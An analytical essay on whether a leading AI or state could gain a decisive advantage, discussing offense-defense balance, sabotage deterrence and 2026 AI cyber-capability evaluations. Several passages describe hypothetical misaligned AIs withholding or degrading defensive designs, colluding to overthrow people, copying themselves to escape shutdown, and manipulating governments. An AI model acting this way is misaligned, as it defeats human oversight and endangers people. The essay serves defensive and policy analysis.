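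A long build also gives defenders more chances to notice the weapon. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make major discoveries inside a data center with almost nothing visible from outside. Even if it could, factories and sea trials would be harder to hide. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country is less likely to attack first if it believes it has time to respond, but may strike before the weapon is ready if it expects a rival to gain a sudden, decisive advantage. Sytsma similarly finds that in economic competition, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is still small.

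The leader therefore has good reason to disguise what it is building. It could lay the first sensors as part of an ocean research project, and the defenders might have to choose between ignoring the project and attacking a fleet of research ships.

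## Whether weaker AI can defend against stronger AI

A navy that notices the leader's first sensors still has to counter them, and its AI may be months behind the system that designed them. In the timetable, the defenders can design a countermeasure once their AI reaches a certain level. That level could be so low that the lag hardly matters, or it could keep rising if the leader's AI finds a way around everything a weaker AI designs.

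### Why defenders may not need equal AI

A countermeasure can be much simpler than the technology it defeats. In July 1943, British bombers blinded German radar over Hamburg, among the most advanced technologies of the war, by dropping strips of aluminum foil. Similarly, a navy that fears for its submarines could put missiles on trucks, which takes no AI. In the timetable, g is then larger than L, and the defenders only have to wait for news of the weapon before they start. In the starting case, they hear about it in month 3 and finish in month 9, four months before the leader would have won.

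Sometimes the weapon is simpler than the countermeasure, as when a disease is easier to make than to cure. If the countermeasure in the starting case needs AI six months more advanced than the weapon does, then g is −6, and any lead of more than a month is enough to make the weapon decisive.

Defenders can also make up for worse AI with more of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 11 percent of the world's AI compute, so everyone else together has about eight times as much. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, OpenAI would need to be about 11 months ahead in efficiency for its chips to do as much work as everyone else's combined. But this assumes that many copies of a weaker AI can replace a few copies of a stronger one, which is probably true for searching a million hours of sonar recordings but probably not for thinking of a new physical principle.

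The defenders would also have to pool their compute, although many compete with one another and some may side with the leader. A large state faces a smaller coalition than a company does, because it already controls much of the world's industry and has allies. An AI acting for itself would start with whatever its developer let it use, and would have to buy or steal anything more, or persuade people to give it access.

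Starting early can matter more than having good AI. If the countermeasure takes 15 months, as in one of the timetable's cases, the defenders lose even with equal AI. But if they start three months before the leader can design the weapon, they finish in month 12, a month before the leader would have won.

To start early enough, defenders must prepare without knowing which attack is coming. Offline backups help against almost any computer attack, and spare transformers help restore the power grid whether a hacker or a missile damaged it. Clean indoor air slows most airborne diseases, including ones nobody has designed yet. But each measure covers only one class of attack, and the leader will look for a class the defenders have neglected.

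### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in detail for this kind of preparation in a July 2025 essay about *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo (2025) republished the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and replied to it in comments.

In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. It lets them infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI nearly godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they were, even though it has cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install sensors,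 lamps and filters in buildings.

Buterin would combine several partial defenses against disease. He guesses that filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut transmission fourfold, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it another threefold, and a mild boost to the immune system could cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, and he gives a range of 10- to 20-fold. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would be just enough, but a tenfold cut would not. He expects much larger reductions to be possible eventually. Because a designed disease might spread better than measles or escape the tests, he also wants devices that search the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences.

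He is similarly optimistic about software. An attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug finder would find many flaws at first, but once developers have such tools too, they can remove the flaws before releasing a program. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. That is weak support for so strong a conclusion. Attacks and repairs in 2026 provide a better test. He would protect people against manipulation by giving them AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. A Taiwanese app already checks suspicious messages this way. Equipping politicians, civil servants and programmers might be enough at first, since everything important in *AI 2027* happens within one election cycle.

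Buterin thinks a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and he says his disease measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. He hopes a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a comfortable position from attacking. This seems right for a state, which would face angry survivors with nuclear weapons, but it is less convincing for an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon and so has little to lose.

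Buterin also says that defense can work only if Consensus-1 does not control every local security force, cannot disable all the other defenses at once by hacking them, and has not persuaded everyone that defenses are unnecessary. He accepts that defense is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up, so his disagreement with Kokotajlo is mostly about whether such a lead is inevitable. He adds that his argument is stronger if AI progresses more slowly than in the scenario, and Kokotajlo agrees.

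### Who would design the defenses

Kokotajlo denies that everyone else's technology stops advancing in the scenario. He expects the leading companies to buy, partner with or crush their competitors during 2028. Amazing inventions keep arriving, but nearly all come from AIs working toward the same takeover. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made the same point about Buterin's filters and sensors. If the best AIs have formed a coalition and a particular defense would stop them, they can decline to invent it or deliver a poor version.

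Tom Davidson doubted that the AIs could do this unnoticed. Employees could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare its answer with a list drawn up by human experts. If the AI had left out an excellent project that the experts thought of, that would be evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on what such an omission means. He gave the example of OpenAI, which he said could do much more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but outsiders can't tell whether that reflects bad intentions or ordinary differences of opinion. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the check would have a substantial effect if the whole company wanted it. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but he expected the leadership to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to be suspicious.

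The argument is much weaker if the leader is a state whose rivals have their own AI. Chinese engineers who ask a Chinese model to design quieter submarines don't need an American model's help. Kokotajlo concedes that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could stop any particular method of attack, including biological weapons, if it prepared carefully. But he fears that an AI six months behind would lose during a very fast takeoff, because the stronger one might find a plan that the weaker one had missed, or a way to undermine the countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making it trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

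Davidson answered that six months seems fine if an attacker needs years to build physical infrastructure. The timetable supports him for weapons like the submarine sensors, where even the starting case requires a lead of more than seven months. But if the defenders never work out what the leader is building, it supports Kokotajlo, because S then falls after the attack, and better filters or quieter submarines may not protect against the weapon the leader uses.

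Even successful defenses may not prevent defeat. In Kokotajlo's example, France's power grid and computer networks resist every attempt to hack them, but by then Consensus-1 has an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories, which France would still have to beat. Hardening can prevent a sudden defeat, but the side with more industry will probably win the longer war that follows. The extra time is still valuable if the defenders can retaliate or find allies.

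One way to deny an AI that army is to have several companies supply the AI for different military units. Finnveden suggested this but worried that the systems might all be misaligned and agree to overthrow people and divide the gains. Davidson saw no reason why the AIs would deal only with one another. People can offer an AI a reward for exposing the others, and can use courts and contracts to make the offer credible, whereas the AIs could not legally enforce an agreement to overthrow people. Finnveden agreed that such offers are worth making but doubted that people would credibly promise an AI a large share of all future resources. That doubt matters less if an AI values a second billion dollars much less than the first, because it might then accept a reward that a few people could afford.

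A simpler worry is that people could build the defenses but won't do so in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots, and why nobody had built one beforehand. One missing product is weak evidence, but the objection applies whether the attacker is a state or an AI. Most buildings still don't have Buterin's air filters, even though the filters don't require superintelligence.

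### Byrnes's case against defensive AI

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AI would often fail to stop a dangerous one. His reasons are that attack is easier than defense, people would not trust the well-behaved AI, and its resources would be limited. He thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems.

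Attack can be easier than defense because a defender has to protect every target while an attacker can choose one. Guarding a thousand waterworks takes far more effort than poisoning one of them. But someone who wants to rule the world has to succeed more than once. In the submarine example, the leader has to find almost every submarine while the defenders need only a few to survive, which favors the defenders. An AI acting for itself might need less at first. If it only wants to avoid being shut down, a single unguarded data center could be enough, although it would still have to overcome everyone else later.

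If attack really is so much easier than defense, a long lead isn't necessary, and a lead may not keep the leader safe. Followers with weaker AI could also attack easily, and so could a small group with a stolen model. Byrnes's argument therefore supports the claim that many capable AIs would be dangerous more than the claim that the most capable one would win.

An AI able to stop a fast attack might need dangerous powers, so the people deploying it would have to trust it. Suppose a hostile AI is copying itself from one data center to another, and a defensive AI could stop it within minutes by taking control of the machines. Approving each step might take officials hours, but if they grant the authority in advance, the defensive AI might misuse it. When two states confront each other, both governments have this problem, since the one with the stronger AI must also decide whether to let it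 fire the weapon. An AI acting for itself doesn't have this problem because it needs nobody's permission. Many defenses require little trust, however. For example, an AI can propose a better air filter without having the power to do anything else.

Obeying the law can put defenders further behind an AI that ignores it. A security company can protect its customers' computers but usually can't break into a stranger's to stop an attack. Police generally have to stay within their own territory, and an army that crosses a border may start a war. A hostile AI can steal money and computing power wherever it finds them. In return, lawful defenders have tax revenue, soldiers and public cooperation, and they can order a power company to disconnect a data center.

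The law restrains defenders less when the leader is a state. Governments accept very different rules once a war has begun, and the leader's own officials may refuse unlawful orders. The main danger is in the months before a war, when the leader is building and the defenders have no legal reason to interfere. Some routes to power might never give them such a reason. For example, the company in Kokotajlo's lobbying example could gain control of a government largely by legal means.

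Byrnes concludes that only extreme measures may work. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating artificial general intelligence, build a massive defense after a catastrophe, or rely on friendly AI that would not let them correct it or shut it down. He thinks people are unlikely to take such measures, since responsible actors would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively and a small mistake could be disastrous. The third measure avoids slow human approval by giving up human control, so an error in the AI's goals would leave people with the problem they were trying to prevent.

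### When added effort favors attack and when it favors defense

Byrnes and Buterin could both be right, at different times. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that extra investment by both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later. In their example, a wall along half of a border is nearly useless because the attacker goes around it, but a wall twice as long stops the attacker everywhere. France fortified only part of its eastern border before 1940, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium. If France and Germany had both been able to spend twice as much, France might have done better.

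The same logic applies to flaws in software. Suppose that a program has N flaws, that the attacker makes A units of effort and the defenders D units, and that one unit finds one flaw on average until none are left. The defenders repair whatever they find. If each side finds flaws at random, the attacker can expect to end up with

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

flaws that the defenders have missed. The first factor is the number the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defenders haven't found. With 100 flaws in the program, the results are as follows.

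| Defenders' effort | Usable flaws for an attacker with equal effort | Usable flaws for an attacker with four times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 36 |
| 25 | 19 | 75 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they find mostly different flaws, so more effort by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. With enough effort, the defenders find so many that few remain for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe mostly consider opponents with equal resources, but the last column applies their formula to a stronger attacker. Having four times the effort helps the attacker enormously at first but hardly at all once the defenders have found 90 flaws. In the end, the defenders' own total effort protects them, however much effort the attacker makes.

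A lead could therefore be decisive only for a limited period. Suppose the defenders start with 10 units of effort, the leader has four times as many, and both totals grow tenfold in a year. The leader would have the most usable flaws after about five months and none after twelve. The defenders would then be safe without having caught up with the leader, provided they survived the first year.

The formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime and that the two sides search independently. If similar AIs tend to find the same flaws, the defenders do better. When both sides put in 10 units of effort and find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has none left to use, compared with nine when the searches are independent. This overlap helps less against a stronger attacker. If the leader puts in 40 units of effort and finds everything the defenders find, it can still use 30 flaws, compared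 with 36 when the searches are independent.

A bigger difficulty is that better AI may find flaws that weaker AI can't find at all. If 10 of the 100 flaws are too subtle for the defenders' AI and the leader finds all 10, the leader will still have those 10 to exploit however hard the defenders search. One flaw might be enough to disable a command network. The defenders could still disconnect the network or replace the program with a much simpler one.

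Better weapons cause the same problem on a battlefield. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, the front has ten places to attack, each place fits at most one unit of attacking troops and one of defending troops, and the attacker needs more than twice the defenders' strength to break through. Half a unit of defenders at every place stops an army of any size, because the attacker can't fit in enough troops. But if the leader's AI designs weapons that let its troops break through with just over half the defenders' strength, half of each attacking unit gets through even when the defenders fill every place to capacity.

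The result therefore carries over to a leader with more of the same AI, but not always to one with better AI. It depends on local defense superiority, Garfinkel and Dafoe's term for when a defender who fully covers one point holds it. Weaker AI can provide that where there is a physical limit, as with an air filter that catches every particle of a certain size, but not in a contest that the leader can win by being cleverer. The leader in their model is also a state or any other attacker with the same resources. An AI acting for itself gains from the early, dangerous period only if it is ready to act before the period ends.

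### Nuclear retaliation

A country with weaker AI can still deter a much stronger opponent if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. If it has 300 missile launchers and the AI leader has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, about three will survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is only 5 percent. Even with a 99.9 percent success rate, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one launcher survives and could be used to retaliate.

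The assumption of independence matters more than the percentages. If all the launchers depend on the same command network, the leader might disable them all by hacking it. Stronger AI would be most dangerous if it found a shared weakness like this. A weaker country can guard against it by using several kinds of launcher and separate ways of sending orders, some of them decades old.

The leader could also try to shoot down the surviving missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss missile defense as a case where extra investment by both sides probably keeps helping the attacker, and here the attacker is the country that retaliates. In the model they use, if A missiles face D interceptors divided evenly among them, the expected number of hits is

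Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A),

where P is the chance that one interceptor destroys its missile and Q is the chance that a missile that gets past them hits its target. They apply it to missiles fired at a ship, but the arithmetic is the same for a city. If P is 80 percent and every missile that gets through hits, 300 interceptors would let through 0.8 of 100 missiles on average. Against 150 missiles, the same interceptors would let through six. A country that can build missiles can therefore offset some of the leader's progress without better AI. If the leader's AI raises P to 95 percent, however, the expected hits from 150 missiles fall to about 0.4, and the country needs still more missiles or some decoys.

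Retaliation is less useful against gradual domination. A government can plausibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but few would believe the threat if a rival were buying up the country's industry or manipulating its elections. Nuclear retaliation also protects only countries that have nuclear weapons and the allies they are willing to fight for.

An AI acting for itself may be hard to deter with the threat of nuclear retaliation. It has no population to protect, and it might run in data centers all over the world, including the retaliating country's own. A nuclear war would still harm it, because it needs chips and electricity. But before retaliating, a government would have to know that the AI was responsible, and an AI with influence over that government might make sure the government blamed someone else.

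### Sabotage before the weapon exists

Weaker states could try to stop the leader's AI project rather than wait for an attack. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state seemed close to gaining sole control of a superintelligence, its rivals would threaten to disable its project, starting with mild measures and escalating if the work continued.

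Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why a state would not need equal AI to deter a rival. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AIs design their own successors with very little human oversight. They argue that even a state's allies would have reason to fear such research, because the developer might lose control of the result.

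In the timetable, sabotage shortens the lead directly. If sabotage completely stopped an American project for seven months, the average Chinese lag, Chinese developers would catch up. Cutting off the project's supply of new chips would have a smaller effect, because its researchers could keep improving their algorithms with the chips they already had. The leader could also sabotage the followers, and its better AI might help it attack their projects and protect its own.

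To act in time, a state has to know how far its rival has progressed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this is harder than the plan's supporters acknowledge. David Abecassis also objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear and that states couldn't monitor them. He suggests that autonomous research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years. They add that vague red lines can still deter, just as the United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response. But deliberate vagueness is much less useful if one side can't tell that its rival has already begun.

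In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also question whether either the United States or China can gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a small gap into an enormous one, as in Kokotajlo's very fast scenarios. If they are wrong, a state could start a war to prevent a danger that didn't exist.

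Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its AI program whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it may as well defy the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100, giving in is worth zero, and sabotage does 5 worth of harm beyond the loss of the program. Defying the threat is then worthwhile if the chance of escaping sabotage is above about 5 percent. To deter the state, sabotage would need to be almost certain to succeed or do much more harm. MIRI doubts that sabotage could reliably stop progress at all.

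Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway but think the threat of sabotage would still help. A racing state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These benefits are more modest than preventing superintelligence. They also say many objections to their plan apply to any race to superintelligence, since frightened states would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed a system for it. That is a fair answer to critics who fear escalation, but it doesn't show that sabotage would succeed.

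*Against racing to AGI* argues that the plan might become more dangerous over time. AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage impossible, and laboratories could learn to resist cyberattacks. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be highly unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects so much that rivals see it as a serious escalation. But leaving a company open to foreign sabotage also makes its models easier to steal, and theft could give many more people access to dangerous AI.

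Sabotage against an AI acting for itself has to happen before the AI escapes. While the AI runs in a few known data centers, a foreign state could destroy them, although the developer could shut the AI down with far less damage if it recognized the danger. Once the AI has copied itself elsewhere, bombing the original data centers accomplishes little.

### Dependence on the leader's AI

Many defenders have no advanced AI of their own and rent it from the leader. As long as the leader sells them its best system, their lag is close to zero. If the leader cuts them off on the day it can first design the weapon, they lag by as much as the next-best system they can get. In the timetable's starting case, a country that falls back on an open-weight model eight months behind would have a lag one month too long.

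An abrupt cutoff would also warn customers, so a leader that wants to avoid notice might keep selling them a weaker version, or one that gives worse answers about submarines. It might also read their questions. If a navy asked the leader's AI how to fix a noisy propeller, the leader would learn of a sound it could use to track that navy's vessels. A state could order its companies to do all this, and an AI acting for itself could do it without its developer knowing.

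Buterin proposes that defenders run their own AI on their own machines. He supports public AI projects and warns against hostility to open-weight models, since these help maintain a balance of power. Kokotajlo agrees that such hostility becomes riskier if defense depends on several capable AIs. But he doubts that officials in his scenario could find a trustworthy AI that was only slightly weaker than the leader's. The Chinese rival's AI might be strong enough, but it would also be untrustworthy, and American officials wouldn't rely on it to check an American one.

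At the present pace, a developer six months behind has about a third of the leader's effective compute, so an open-weight model that far behind could still catch many of the tricks in a rented system's work. In a scenario as fast as *AI 2027*, where six months of progress multiplies effective compute by about a million, the work might be too advanced for the weaker model to check.

Defenders could instead ask the leader's AI for designs that they can verify. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Buterin's essay, thinks this would fail against a superintelligence even if it had to supply a mathematical proof, because it could exploit errors in the program that checks the proof or mislead people about what the proof had established. That risk is greatest for complicated designs. A laboratory can test an air filter by blowing harmless particles at it and counting how many come through, without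 understanding the AI that designed it. There is no comparable test for the software of a missile-warning network, where one hidden flaw could go unnoticed until an attack.

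## Cybersecurity in 2026 as a test of the defenders' position

No leader has yet tried to field a decisive weapon with AI, so nobody can check the timetable against a real case. Software security is the closest available case, and it provides evidence on points that would be guesswork for submarine sensors. Government testers give each new model the same simulated attacks, so they can date when a capability first appears and when weaker developers' models reach it. Anthropic kept one of its strongest models from the public, which created a real gap between possession and release. Defenders have also used these models to find and repair flaws, and some have published how many they fixed.

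### How long one lead lasted

Britain's AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

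The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the simulated attack. It came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and also finished 3 of 10 attempts. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, describes a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished 6 of 10 attempts. This version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had matched the model that Anthropic announced in April, but not the newer version Anthropic had in May, which a count of new model names would miss.

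Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to finish, succeeding once in 10 attempts in joint testing by UK AISI and CAISI (2026). Moonshot released the model on 16 July, 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. It had planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later published them.

| Model | Announced or released in 2026 | Finished, out of 10 attempts | Average steps, out of 32 |
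|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 3 | |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Same name, tested by May | 6 | |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 16 July | 1 | 17 |

If finishing once counts as catching up, the lead over open-weight models lasted a little over three months. But Kimi K3 averaged only about as many steps as Opus 4.6, a model more than five months older, and the best American models had by then reached an average of 28.5. In a separate test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The strongest models achieved the most serious result on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

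The follower's one finish against three is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that unfavorable to the follower about 29 percent of the time. But Kimi K3 also completed fewer steps on average than the April version of Mythos Preview, so the lead probably lasted longer than 100 days.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal can try many companies and rob the ones he gets into, so a success rate of one in ten is useful. A state that has to disable particular networks needs a much higher rate. The most reliable model that the two institutes had tested by then succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. If it made one independent attempt at each of ten such networks, it would succeed at all ten only about 3 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰). More attempts would improve the odds, but on a real network a failed attempt may alert the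 defenders.

### The measured lag on cyber tasks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both candidates for the best open-weight model when they were released. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a cap on the amount of text it could process. Eighteen of the tasks were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight required an expert with at least ten years of security experience. AISI then looked for closed models with similar success rates and compared release dates.

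GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI summarizes these results as a lag of four to seven months, but this leaves out the worst result, V4 Pro's on the same network. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it came out.

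AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or can't stay on track through a long task. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, since a long attack requires both abilities. The longer lags are therefore probably the better guide to whole operations, though there is less evidence for them.

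For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the followers are now fewer months behind. It is less clear that they have narrowed the gap in capability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the old lag meant that the leader could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as the follower could, and the new lag reduces this to 1.8 to 2.8 times. But in November 2025 AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. If that was right for 2025, the leader could then handle tasks only 1.7 to 2.4 times as long, and the gap in capability has grown slightly even though the lag in months has shrunk.

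Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better than either trend predicted. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI couldn't measure by how much. AISI warns that the July result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3's one success suggests that they may, at least in part.

AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from the cyber results. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks cyber skill increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, a follower that improves its general model gets much of the cyber skill without aiming for it. There is no reason to expect the same of underwater acoustics, where progress also depends on recordings and experiments at sea.

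### Early access and the adaptation buffer

In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer." She argued that using this time to prepare is more realistic than trying to keep the capability from spreading. AISI similarly describes the cyber lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models.

The lag works in the opposite direction here from the submarine example, where the leader is the attacker and a longer lag hurts the defenders. In Toner's case, a friendly leader gives defenders its AI at time zero and the attackers wait L months for an equivalent. The defenders are then safe if

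D < L,

where D is again the time they need to field the countermeasure. A lag of six months gives them six months to work. The same measured lag can therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on who has the better AI.

Anthropic tried to use such a buffer when it announced Mythos Preview. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to launch partners and more than 40 other organizations for defensive work. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would use them less carefully. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

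Some partners quickly used it to find flaws in their own software. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as a comparable search with an older Claude model had found in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports both companies' results.

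Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, have gone far more slowly. Anthropic's public record of the flaws it finds in this software listed 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which 217, or about 0.6 percent, were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, but its count comes from Anthropic's record.

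The figure of 217 understates what the project achieved because the record covers only what Anthropic itself finds in open-source projects (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). It omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Mozilla's 271 patches alone exceed the recorded total.

The number of findings may also overstate the danger. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. It claims that 94.2 percent of its findings are genuine, which VulnCheck doubts. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning tool. Defenders can also put off fixing flaws that nobody would exploit. VulnCheck could trace 442 entries in the public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic, about half a percent of the year's total, and knew of attackers using only two of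 them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier is even more skeptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and he criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to judge this. If he is right, attackers with other models could have found many of the same flaws in April, and the partners' head start was shorter than it seemed.

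Even with these corrections, the bottleneck has clearly moved. Anthropic says that finding flaws used to limit progress, and that the limit is now how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. The partners had the leader's AI from the beginning, so their L was zero and what remained was almost entirely D.

OpenAI has taken a related approach. The top level of its cyber risk scale, Critical, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and it later classified the model as Critical. Ordinary customers get a version that refuses most such work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get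 around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to widen access and loosen these restrictions for defensive work through a program called Daybreak. A developer that publishes its weights can't treat customers differently in this way, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can withdraw the copies.

Money can speed up the repairs. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat set up Lightwell, a project with $5 billion of investment and 20,000 engineers, to fix flaws in open-source software, including the old versions that companies still run. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, it has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries since June. This is nearly twice the total in Anthropic's record but still small compared with the number of findings. Much of the effort goes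 into adapting each fix to an old version without breaking the customer's other software, which takes testing as well as good code.

### Repair times and attack times

A fix protects nobody until it is installed. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws on a US government list of those under active attack. The security company Mandiant put the average time from patch to first exploitation at about five days in 2023. Both figures predate the models discussed here, but they show that attackers were already much faster than most of their victims.

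The 55 days are well within the lag of four to seven months, but they cover only installation, the last stage of D. Suppose that checking a finding, reporting it and writing the fix take two months. Half of the affected organizations would then be safe after about four months, the short end of the lag, and the other half would still be exposed. If a flaw waits in a queue for half a year, nearly all of even a seven-month lag has passed before anyone writes a patch.

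Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI that can turn a known flaw into a working attack makes this more dangerous. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organizations to install fixes within hours, not days. Few organizations that needed 55 days in 2024 are likely to have become that fast, and those that run hospitals or power stations have good reason to test a patch before installing it.

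Real attacks suggest that the buffer matters less than the tests imply, because many attackers don't need the best AI. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a security-testing tool that criminals had used with AI models against organizations around the world since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says that some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one group of attacks, criminals took about 67,000 people's personal data from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, capable enough and rarely refuse harmful requests.

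A full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro is much less capable, but for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could use it to try to attack about 70 different companies, some of which will have left an old weakness unrepaired.

In the large organizations covered by the NCSC's annual report, 88 percent of incidents began through one of four familiar routes, including phishing and misuse of valid accounts. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections more than AI, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Many organizations didn't use the adaptation buffer for these weaknesses, which began long before Mythos Preview.

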